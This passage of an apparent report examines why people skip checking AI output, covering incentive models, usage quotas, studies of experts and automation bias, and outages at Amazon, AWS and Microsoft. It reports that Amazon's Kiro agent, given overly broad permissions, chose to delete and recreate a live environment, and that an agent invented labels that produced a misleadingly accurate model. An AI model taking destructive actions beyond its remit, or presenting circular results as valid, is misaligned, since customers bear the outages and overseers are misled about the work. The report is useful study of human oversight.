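Suppose the fast worker, whose manual cost is 1, has the weak checker's reliability of 0.15. Working by hand is worth 3.5 to this worker and delegating to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time is worth 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand and the employer gets 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating is worth 3.8, so the worker switches and still finds checking not worth the effort. The employer's return then falls to 26 × 0.70 − 12 = 6.2, because the worker's manual work succeeded 75% of the time and the AI's unchecked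 work succeeds only 70% of the time.

The employer loses only when the AI's success rate is between about 68%, where this worker switches to it, and about 74%, where the employer breaks even. Above that, both gain even though nobody checks. An employer whose AI is already more accurate than its staff on a particular kind of task is unlikely to lose much this way. That may now be true of some coding tasks, but it is harder to know for investigations because the AI's accuracy varies with the evidence it had.

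Workers also have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI in the main example succeeded 95% of the time, the strong checker would catch only 18% of its errors instead of 69%, and would stop checking entirely above a success rate of about 97%. The employer would still be better off, with a return of 12.9, because the AI would make few errors, but would have to pay to have more of them caught. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

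Better AI can also change who takes on the work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) analyses academic peer review, in which a reviewer can decline a paper, review it properly, or accept it and leave the work to AI. Past a certain level of AI capability, less conscientious reviewers who used to decline begin to accept papers and leave the work to AI, so the journal finds more reviewers but their average effort falls.

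### How far the assumptions hold

In the example, a complete check costs 1 and the task costs 3, because Huang and colleagues assume that doing a task costs much more than checking it. That assumption often fails when the task is to find a root cause, since checking the answer can mean gathering nearly all the evidence again. If a complete check also cost 3, the strong checker would catch 47% of errors instead of 69%, and the employer would get 7.7 instead of 9.2. The reliability below which workers do not check at all would rise from 0.19 to 0.57. In this model, then, people will skip checks more often in investigations than in most other work.

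Redoing a task after a caught error may also succeed less often than the formula assumes, because tasks that defeat the AI are probably harder than average for people too. If the strong checker could solve only half of them, the employer's return would fall from 9.2 to 7.2, still above the 6.6 from manual work. The worker in the analysis also never rejects a correct answer, but real checkers sometimes do.

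Huang and colleagues show how one could fit the mathematics to data, using the records of a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI, but they don't test whether people behave this way. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone managed 36.8%. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician with AI matched the experts on only one more case than the AI alone. The fit also assumes that the clinician chose the best level of effort, so it isn't evidence that people do.

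Reputation is not a separate element, but it is easy to include by raising the worker's loss from failure. If that loss rose from 6 to about 8.7, even the weak checker would begin to check a little. This penalty exists in practice. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes research in which many recipients of such work came to see the sender as less reliable, creative and trustworthy. The penalty deters people only if the recipient notices the problem and connects it with the sender. People may discover that a root cause was wrong only months later, when nobody remembers who proposed it.

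The worker also faces only one task, while real reviewers see hundreds. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who review code from AI agents and finds that they approve more and comment less as they gain experience. From the first tenth of their experience to the last, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words fell by 28%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper interprets this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less. Some of the decline could be reasonable if reviewers had learned that the agents' code was usually good, but comment counts don't measure the quality of the code.

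Huang and colleagues relax several other assumptions. They let tasks vary in difficulty, let workers reuse part of a faulty answer, and let checking take place over several rounds. These changes shift the boundaries between the three ways of working, but some workers still delegate when doing so hurts the employer.

### Pressure from targets, volume and deadlines

Many employers now push staff to use AI, and the same calculation can include a reward for using it. The fast worker with weak checking skills gets 3.5 by doing the task by hand and 3.1 by delegating it to the 65% AI, so a bonus of 0.5 for using AI makes delegating the better option for that worker. The employer's return then falls from 7.2 to 4.9, before subtracting the bonus. The bonus gives the worker no reason to check, because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

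The best evidence on such targets comes from a Chinese medical-device company. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal chatbot. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had ever used the chatbot rose from 14.8% before the rule to 59.1% three months later. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month, and 31% of queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work.

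The company later halved the target, and its branches made the change at different times, which let the researchers compare them. The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, and repeated or off-task queries made up roughly 90% of the reduction. Among the sales staff, the only group with individual results, monthly sales rose by 7%. Gong and colleagues cannot tell whether this came from the time saved, better use of the chatbot or a calmer end to the month. Pointless queries also differ from unchecked diagnoses, but the study shows that people will produce whatever their employer counts, in this case queries, even if their real work suffers somewhat.

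Software companies have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they used. Some employees ran agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their scores. One told the newspaper, "There is just so much pressure to use these tools." Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the scores affected much beyond prestige. Amazon has since closed the leaderboard, and by October it was telling engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against ‘Tokenmaxxing’ as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). It has not dropped the measures altogether. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits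 AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, describes the new guidance as revising how the company defines the software engineer's role.

Even without a prize, people may overuse AI for fear of looking as if they are falling behind. An engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about inflating token use to avoid being seen as using too little AI. The company's dashboards also track the share of code that AI writes. Merz (2026), a programmer who worked at Meta, recalls in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase* that a decent rating required generating at least 90% of one's code with AI. Merz lost that job in May and suspects that reluctance about AI was one of the reasons, so this is the account of one person with a grievance. Such a target is directly relevant to checking because it applies to code that goes into the product.

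A larger volume of work makes the problem worse. Merz describes reviewers skimming pull requests because they arrive ever faster. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, a designer at a mid-sized technology company says staff were ordered to use agents for broad changes and had no way to evaluate that much code. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

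When Huang and colleagues add a time limit, some workers who would rather do the task by hand no longer have time to, and those who are also weak checkers delegate without checking. This matches what workers report. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. Of these, 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, and the main reason they gave was being stretched too thin. They may overstate this, because overwork is easier to admit than carelessness. Of all respondents, 41% said that their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. One executive complained that the organisation valued quantity and the use of AI above quality.

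An employer could reward checking instead, but only if it knew who had checked. Fahn and Li, in an essay on workslop, observe that length, polish and coherence used to be imperfect but useful signs of effort. People can now use AI to produce all three with little effort. A manager who receives two well-written diagnoses may be unable to tell which one took an afternoon's work, and will tend to reward whoever delivered first.

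### Incentives or misjudgement?

Incentives explain a good deal, but that explanation assumes the worker knows how often the AI is wrong. A worker who overestimates the AI can do harm even without a conflict of interest. Suppose the strong checker believes that the AI succeeds 95% of the time when the true figure is 65%. Effort falls from 0.56 to 0.06, and the check catches 18% of errors instead of 69%. The employer's return drops from 9.2 to 6.1, which is less than it got from manual work. The worker's return also drops, from 4.35 to 3.5.

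A rough way to distinguish the two causes is to consider what a worker would do after learning the AI's true error rate. A worker who had misjudged the AI would check more, even with no change in pay, while one who skips checks because of incentives benefits from skipping them and would carry on. The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* behaved like workers who misjudge the AI. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% and the real rate was 30%, they made about seven fewer look-ups per draft. They corrected every wrong figure that their look-ups exposed, so the additional errors they missed came from looking less.

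In people, the effects of weak incentives and a mistaken view of the AI are hard to separate. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In one experiment, as PsyPost describes it, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. The bonus changed the incentive and the feedback corrected the participants' view of the AI, so the experiment can't show which of the two led them to reject more of the advice. Even with both, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Using the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it had misled them, which a theory based on incentives alone does not predict.

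People report both causes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately paid less attention to work that did not seem to deserve more. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One of them had stopped without deciding to, and recalled that the AI's citation of an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

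The online shop engineer's mistake looks more like misjudgement. Opening the database graphs would have taken minutes, and whoever was on duty would probably have had to deal with any outage that evening, so an engineer who doubted the diagnosis would have had good reason to look. Incentives are a better explanation when checking takes hours and errors surface late, as when an overworked analyst has until five o'clock to explain a fall in sales to a manager who will never ask for the evidence.

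## What happens when professionals use AI on a task that needs investigation?

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company as each worked on the same data-science problem with the same AI agent. The group consisted of five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers.

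The problem came from the company's hiring process, where applicants get several days to work on it and may not use AI. The participants had 30 minutes and had access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running as an agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens, speech and prompts.

The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data on how people spend their working hours. Participants had to hand in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. In it, they had to recommend a type of model, run it, show example predictions and discuss what production use would require. But the data did not record who had left. The brief disclosed this gap and made dealing with it part of the task.

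### How a model can be accurate and useless

The agent had no record of which employees had left, so when the researchers tried the task beforehand with a single prompt, it made up a label ("left" or "stayed") for each employee. It based these labels on the same variables that it then used to predict them, and the resulting model's reported accuracy was about 90% or more. This flaw is called label leakage because the model learns from information that already contains the answer.

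Suppose a company has 100 employees, and the agent counts the 20 who work more than ten evening hours a week as having left. The agent then trains a model to predict who left, with evening hours among the inputs. The model learns the ten-hour rule and scores 100% against the agent's labels. Now suppose personnel records show that ten people actually left, and only two of them were among the 20. Of the people the model flags, 10% left, the same share as in the whole company, so the model is no better than random selection at identifying who left.

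Testing a model on data kept out of its training normally guards against misleading scores, but it doesn't here because the agent labelled the held-back employees by the same rule. To find the flaw, someone has to compare that rule with the list of inputs, or question why a forecast of human behaviour came out almost perfect. An analyst could avoid the circularity by building the label from later weeks and predicting it from earlier ones, but would still have to say that the score means little until the company supplies its real records.

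Ma and colleagues found label leakage in 11 of the 20 notebooks, and only 15 of the 20 contained a trained model and so could have had the flaw. None of the 11 people responsible noticed it. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it. The researchers had an OpenAI model propose scores for the notebooks, then checked all 160 scores themselves. They corrected 15, mostly on the item about leakage, which the model had sometimes missed.

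### Finishing the work and understanding it

The researchers scored each notebook for completeness (how much of the required material it contained) and validity (whether the reasoning held up). They also assessed whether participants understood their own work, such as how the label came about and which inputs the model used.

Two researchers used the recordings to rate how much of the decision-making each person kept, from 1 (the agent did everything) to 5 (full human involvement). People who stayed more involved tended to produce less complete notebooks (correlation −0.59) but understand them better (+0.73).

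One senior designer sent only two prompts, first pasting in the brief and asking for a plan, then asking whether the prototype included every required output. The notebook scored 100% for completeness, and the designer scored zero for understanding. The second prompt checked only whether the required parts were present, so a notebook could meet a requirement to report accuracy with a meaningless figure. At the other extreme, a data scientist scored 100% for understanding and 12.5% for completeness.

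The seven participants with the best understanding completed 30% of the notebook on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. The seven's notebooks were somewhat more valid, at 62% against 51%, but the difference could easily be chance in so small a group. Within half an hour, careful work was clearly associated with better understanding, but its link to a better notebook was doubtful.

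Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and twelve novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data-science skills and experience. The experts included all five data scientists, plus two product managers and a software engineer. Several novices were senior in their own fields. Experts more often explored the data first, broke the problem into steps, chose the method themselves and challenged the agent's output. Novices more often pasted in the whole brief, let the agent choose the method and skimmed the result. Experts averaged 51% for understanding and novices 22%, but the novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete.

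However, three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. The low scorers had left nearly everything to the agent. One of them, a data scientist with more than ten years in the role, handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing it. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," the participant said.

Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in their output (+0.68) and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Distrust also did little to help someone who lacked the knowledge to act on it. The participant who trusted AI least, a designer, read the agent's output but admitted to being unable to "pick out issues", and ended with a validity score of 38%.

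Ma and colleagues rightly call these findings hypothesis-generating. They studied 20 people from one company doing one task with one agent. Nobody did the task without AI, so we can't tell from the results whether AI made the work better or worse. Participants also chose how much to delegate, and experts tended to delegate less, so it is hard to separate the effect of involvement from that of expertise. The time limit probably increased the conflict between finishing the task and understanding it, since a careful person with several days might have done both.

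### Errors that nobody caught

After the main task, participants spent another 30 minutes reviewing work without using AI. The researchers gave them a plan and a finished notebook, presented as an AI agent's work, about which employees use Copilot and whether Copilot users collaborate differently. Participants edited the plan and wrote a critique of the notebook. The researchers had planted eight errors.

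| Planted error | Participants who raised it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the people who did not use Copilot | 14 |
| Using a single measure of adoption | 12 |
| Comparing departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| Choosing a bar chart of correlations to show to managers | 8 |
| Treating an arbitrary level of correlation as a conclusion | 5 |
| Scaling a chart so that near-zero values look very different | 3 |
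| Describing steps that the code does not carry out | 0 |
| Never saying that the analysis found no relationship | 0 |

The first five errors are visible in the wording of the plan or the notebook. A reader can find the other three only by comparing a claim or a picture with the code or the numbers behind it. In the last case, the notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, which means no relationship, and went on to describe what a high or a negative correlation would have meant. None of the 20 participants, experts included, pointed out the mismatch.

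This result bears on the difference between using AI and failing to check it, because participants at this stage were not delegating anything and were asked only to find faults. They may have noticed more than they wrote down, and the researchers did not test whether people do better with notebooks written by humans. Still, the result suggests that a colleague asked to look over an analysis will mostly object to its stated choices and can miss a false claim about what the data show.

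### What people say they check

Before the session, participants rated how much human involvement AI agents need in their usual work, using the same five-point scale that the researchers later applied to the recordings. The novices' ratings were about one point higher than their observed involvement. Seven of the twelve novices overstated their involvement, and none understated it. The experts' ratings were about right on average. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the novices' gap, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with surveys, which record only what people remember and choose to report.

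*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, nearly all in the United States. Each respondent described one recent use of AI and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. The survey ran in the summer of 2025, when most respondents used ChatGPT and few used agents.

In 53% of the accounts that the researchers could classify, the respondent ran the code. About 23% inspected the output, 19% read the code and 16% looked at a resulting chart. Just under 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned showing the work to another person. More experienced programmers did not report more checks or different ones.

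The 88 accounts of debugging are the closest to the investigations this report covers. In 31 of them, running the code was the only check, a larger share than for any other common task. Running the code shows whether the error message has gone, but the message can disappear because the programmer fixed the cause or because the new code hides the failure. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell from the accounts which had happened. Respondents may have sensed this difficulty, since they were less confident in their judgement of debugging help than of other help.

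The professionals' confidence in their evaluations was almost unrelated to the number of checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (0.33). Trust in the tool may partly take the place of checking. People who wrote only "I ran it" may have done more than that, so O'Brien and colleagues treat the counts of checks as lower bounds.

One account shows how delegation can work well. A scientist reviewing a paper noticed something wrong in it, described the problem to ChatGPT and pasted in about 2,000 lines of the authors' code. ChatGPT immediately gave the exact location of the error. The reviewer could check this answer because they already knew how the error had affected the results.

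O'Brien and colleagues took their questions about confidence from a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The survey, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who use AI at work at least weekly. Respondents said they had thought critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%. They mostly described critical thinking as working to ensure quality, for instance by refining a prompt or comparing an answer with an outside source.

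The odds that a respondent reported critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. For example, if the chance is 60% at one level of confidence, it is about 43% at the next. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in the respondent's own ability. General trust in AI made no difference once the statistical model included confidence in the AI for the particular task.

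The respondents' explanations include both causes discussed earlier, incentives and misjudgement. Eighty-three mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 called the task trivial and 44 said they lacked time. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. Eleven said that checking was not their job. One of them wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to others on the team, which is safe only if they know that nobody has checked the text yet.

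Lee and colleagues say that their analysis of the survey does not establish causation, although the survey is sometimes cited as proof that AI weakens thinking. People may trust AI most on the tasks that need the least thought. Some respondents confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. A worker who leaves an answer unedited may have considered it carefully and found nothing to change.

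### Why reading an answer first changes the search

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Lee and colleagues define overreliance more narrowly, as accepting a wrong recommendation, so passing on a correct answer unchecked is not overreliance by their definition.

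*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation that distinguishes two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The engineer in the online shop made the first error by adding the retries and the second by never opening the database graphs.

An answer affects an investigation by suggesting where to look. In the earlier example, network faults cause 60% of a company's timeouts. Suppose the company's logs also show a few dropped connections on 80% of days, whatever caused that day's timeouts. An engineer who has just read "network fault" opens the log, finds dropped connections and feels the diagnosis is confirmed. The chance of a network fault is still 60%, because the dropped connections are just as likely to appear when something else caused the timeouts.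 The database graph could have changed the engineer's mind, but the answer gave no reason to open it.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when the correction took extra work.

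Experience only partly protects professionals from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

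Some of what looks like excessive faith in AI may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever answer one sees first. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, all of the advice participants received was written by people, but some was labeled as coming from AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of its label.

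Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

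That gap probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. The doctors with faulty recommendations also lacked good advice on three cases, so they might have scored lower even if they had rejected every error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a stricter measure from a 2012 review. The measure counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer, so it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing that answer.

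Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, kept such a record for some of their 70 clinicians. One group read the diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own, and the other answered first. After seeing the AI's view, the clinicians who had answered first improved their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12 (about 8% of cases).

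The trial also weakens the case against reading the AI's answer first. Clinicians averaged 85% when they read it first and 82% when they read it second, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, although the AI-first group did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group. Anchoring on an answer helps when the answer is usually right, as it was in these written cases, which included all the relevant facts. An engineer who pastes in only an error message can't assume the answer will usually be right, because the AI may be missing facts it needs.

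Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance, according to experiments that *Trusting the Tool* and O'Brien and colleagues both cite, though it takes more effort. But the order can also affect the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently, then compared its diagnoses with the clinicians' in a sample of 58 cases. When the clinician went first and entered three diagnoses, the AI's list included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An engineer who wants a second opinion should therefore give the model the evidence and leave out the suspected cause.

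## What do documented failures show?

In the experiments, the researchers knew the right answer before anyone began. After a real failure, the company has to find the cause itself, and outsiders depend mostly on its public statements and on documents that employees leak. A single case can show what someone delegated, which check might have exposed the error, and who bore the consequences when nobody made that check, but estimating how often unchecked work fails requires counts across many projects.

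### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not pay, see prices or open their account details. More than 22,000 users reported problems to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment". The outage was one of four severe incidents on the retail site within a week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

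Amazon's retail engineers hold a weekly meeting that is normally optional, but Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, asked staff to attend on 10 March and promised a "deep dive" into the outages. According to a leaked briefing note quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, AI was part of the problem. Amazon then published a rebuttal. CNBC had also obtained internal documents, and Roytburg reports what it found.

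| Question | Internal documents, as the two outlets reported them | Amazon's public statement |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents involved AI? | A "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors | One of the outages that the meeting reviewed |
| What went wrong? | Among other things, new uses of AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established" | In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki |
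| Did AI write the faulty code? | The word "assisted" could cover either code or advice | No, in none of the incidents |
| Did the rules change? | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, and the most critical parts of the site get "controlled friction" | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

The first three rows conflict less than they seem to. Amazon was counting a few outages from a single week, while the note described a pattern over months that began, according to an early version, in the third quarter of the previous year. There could have been one AI-related outage that week and several more over half a year. AI-assisted changes also include more than AI-written code, since an engineer can ask a model what to do and then write the code by hand.

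The two accounts in the last row contradict each other. The Financial Times attributes the approval rule to Treadwell's briefing note, while Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. Treadwell may have announced a rule that the company dropped or never put into force, but neither the Financial Times nor Amazon has published the note.

Someone also deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the newspaper, which saw both versions. Whoever did so may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding or, equally, to remove a claim that the incident reviews did not support. Amazon has an interest in the matter because it sells AI coding tools. The newsletter Last Week in AWS, in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, notes that Amazon issued two public corrections in three weeks about outages linked to AI, and recalls none about a routine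 outage. This shows that Amazon is sensitive about the subject, but it is not evidence of what broke the website.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

Even if Amazon's version is entirely accurate, it describes an investigation that went wrong. The engineer needed to know something about how Amazon's systems worked at that moment, but the AI tool answered from an outdated page.

Amazon has not said what the advice was, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a wiki page says that only test servers read a certain settings file. Another team later moves the live servers onto the same file and doesn't update the page. An engineer asks an agent whether the file is safe to edit, and the agent finds the page and says yes. The engineer edits one line by hand, and the live site breaks. The agent reported its source accurately and wrote no code, so a count of failures in AI-written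 code would not include this failure.

An answer based on a company's documentation is in some ways harder to doubt than a chatbot's guess, because the agent has looked something up, uses the company's own names for things, and may link to the page. But a wiki records what somebody believed when they wrote it. In Cloud-OpsBench, the tools returned observations of the failed system, such as its logs and current settings. An agent that reads only documentation has collected no such observations.

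The engineer could have checked the page's date, compared the page with the system's current configuration, or asked the team that ran the system. Amazon does not say whether the engineer did any of these. The engineer may have checked and missed the error, but "following inaccurate advice" more naturally means that the engineer acted on the advice without verifying it.

In the same statement, Amazon says the cause of this incident "was unrelated to AI". It blames a user error, and its own systems for letting that error spread further than it should have. This makes sense as an account of who was responsible, but "unrelated" is hard to accept as an account of what caused the incident. The engineer would presumably have acted differently if the tool had given correct advice or warned that the page was old.

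Amazon has not identified which outage involved the wiki advice, so less is known about who was harmed. The six-hour failure harmed shoppers and the company, but no public evidence connects it with the wiki. Roytburg's headline nevertheless attributes the retail website's crash to the wiki advice, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* introduces the whole week of outages as a lesson about putting AI into production. Amazon later updated its internal guidance, which suggests that it thought the mistake could happen again.

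### An agent with too much access

Three weeks before that rebuttal, Amazon had disputed another report by the same newspaper, about a failure at AWS in mid-December 2025. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter, as GeekWire recounts. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The failure interrupted Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, for 13 hours.

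Amazon did not dispute the interruption but called it "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Somebody had set up a role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer enquiries.

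Both accounts can be true, because the permissions explain why the agent could delete the environment but not why it chose deletion as the repair. An ordinary tool with the same permissions would not have deleted it unless someone typed the command. The comparison with manual work is fair, since a person with those permissions could have made the same bad choice, but Amazon has published nothing about how the agent reached its decision.

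The engineer with the wiki advice could have checked it before acting, but the engineers using Kiro had apparently delegated the action as well as the diagnosis. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Reading the agent's explanation afterwards would have been too late to save the environment. That required narrower permissions or a person to approve destructive steps beforehand. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

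The delay harmed customers who wanted to see their bills in that region, though probably not much. Nobody enquired about it, which is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, but a spending report that is half a day late rarely does much damage.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about which part of the company a second incident happened in. The newspaper reported that Amazon had acknowledged a second incident that did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its post, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

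### The outages of November 2026

Eight months later, many people blamed AI for a series of failures before anyone had investigated them. Microsoft's email service went down worldwide on Thursday 12 November. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States, for only the second time since the attacks of September 2001. On Monday, JPMorgan Chase's systems were unreliable for hours, and customers of other banks had trouble with payments involving Chase.

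That evening the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said of the cause on Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin's source was a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. The contact's theory was that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm older systems. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated", which is hard to reconcile with a common cause. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, told Lichtenberg that he had "the same intuition" and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. Neither man pointed to a particular change that an AI had made.

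The organisations' own explanations were more specific.

| Failure | Explanation from the organisation | Reported connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | A hidden software defect, extra traffic and reduced server capacity | None; Microsoft denied one |
| US air traffic, 13 November | A flood of data destabilised old equipment at 17 of 22 control centres; the FAA was still looking for the root cause | None from the FAA |
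| Chase, 16 November | A software bug in systems on the bank's own premises | A senator's office blamed security patches for flaws that AI had found |

Microsoft's response to a major outage shows how much work a real explanation takes. On 13 November the company said that the outage began with an earlier upgrade to network capacity and had nothing to do with "cyber or AI / agents" (Windows Central, *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*). Two days later, Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) gave a much fuller account.

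In July, Microsoft had begun installing a defective fix on the gateway servers that direct traffic to many of its services. Under heavy load, parts of a Windows process competed for the same lock, which lets only one of them proceed at a time, and the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests had mostly used less powerful machines. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

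Then an automatic system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, onto the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. That alone would raise the load on each remaining server by about 16% if they shared it equally. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others and overloaded those too. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive, so each working server would have had over five times its normal load if total traffic had stayed the same. Waiting requests immediately overwhelmed servers that came back, much as they did the database in the invented online shop. The outage lasted nearly 24 hours.

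Each of the three conditions was harmless alone, so no list of common causes would have produced this diagnosis. Even Microsoft's engineers revised it. The preliminary report attributed the 14% loss of capacity to an unrelated problem the previous day, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published five days later, attributes it to planned maintenance.

The preliminary report's account of the root cause does not cover how Microsoft's engineers wrote the July fix, so a model may have helped. But the company's first denial covers the incident as a whole, and human programmers have always missed defects that appear only on certain hardware under certain traffic. To blame an outage on unverified delegation, an investigator would need to identify the change that triggered it, establish what an AI contributed to that change, find out what the responsible person checked, and show that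 an available check could have exposed the error. Microsoft has published a detailed account of the triggering change. For the wiki incident, Amazon has published a little about the AI's contribution and nothing about what was checked or whether an available check could have exposed the error.

### Patches for flaws that AI found

AI seems to have contributed indirectly to some of the November failures. Models have become very good at finding security flaws, and attackers can use them too, so companies are under pressure to repair flaws quickly. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Sun, quoted in *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (Slashdot,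 2026), had the same account from three sources. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later gave a similar explanation for recent banking glitches.

This is compatible with what Chase said. An FBI official traced the bank's outage to software it had released that Monday, which could have been a security patch, although Chase did not call it one.

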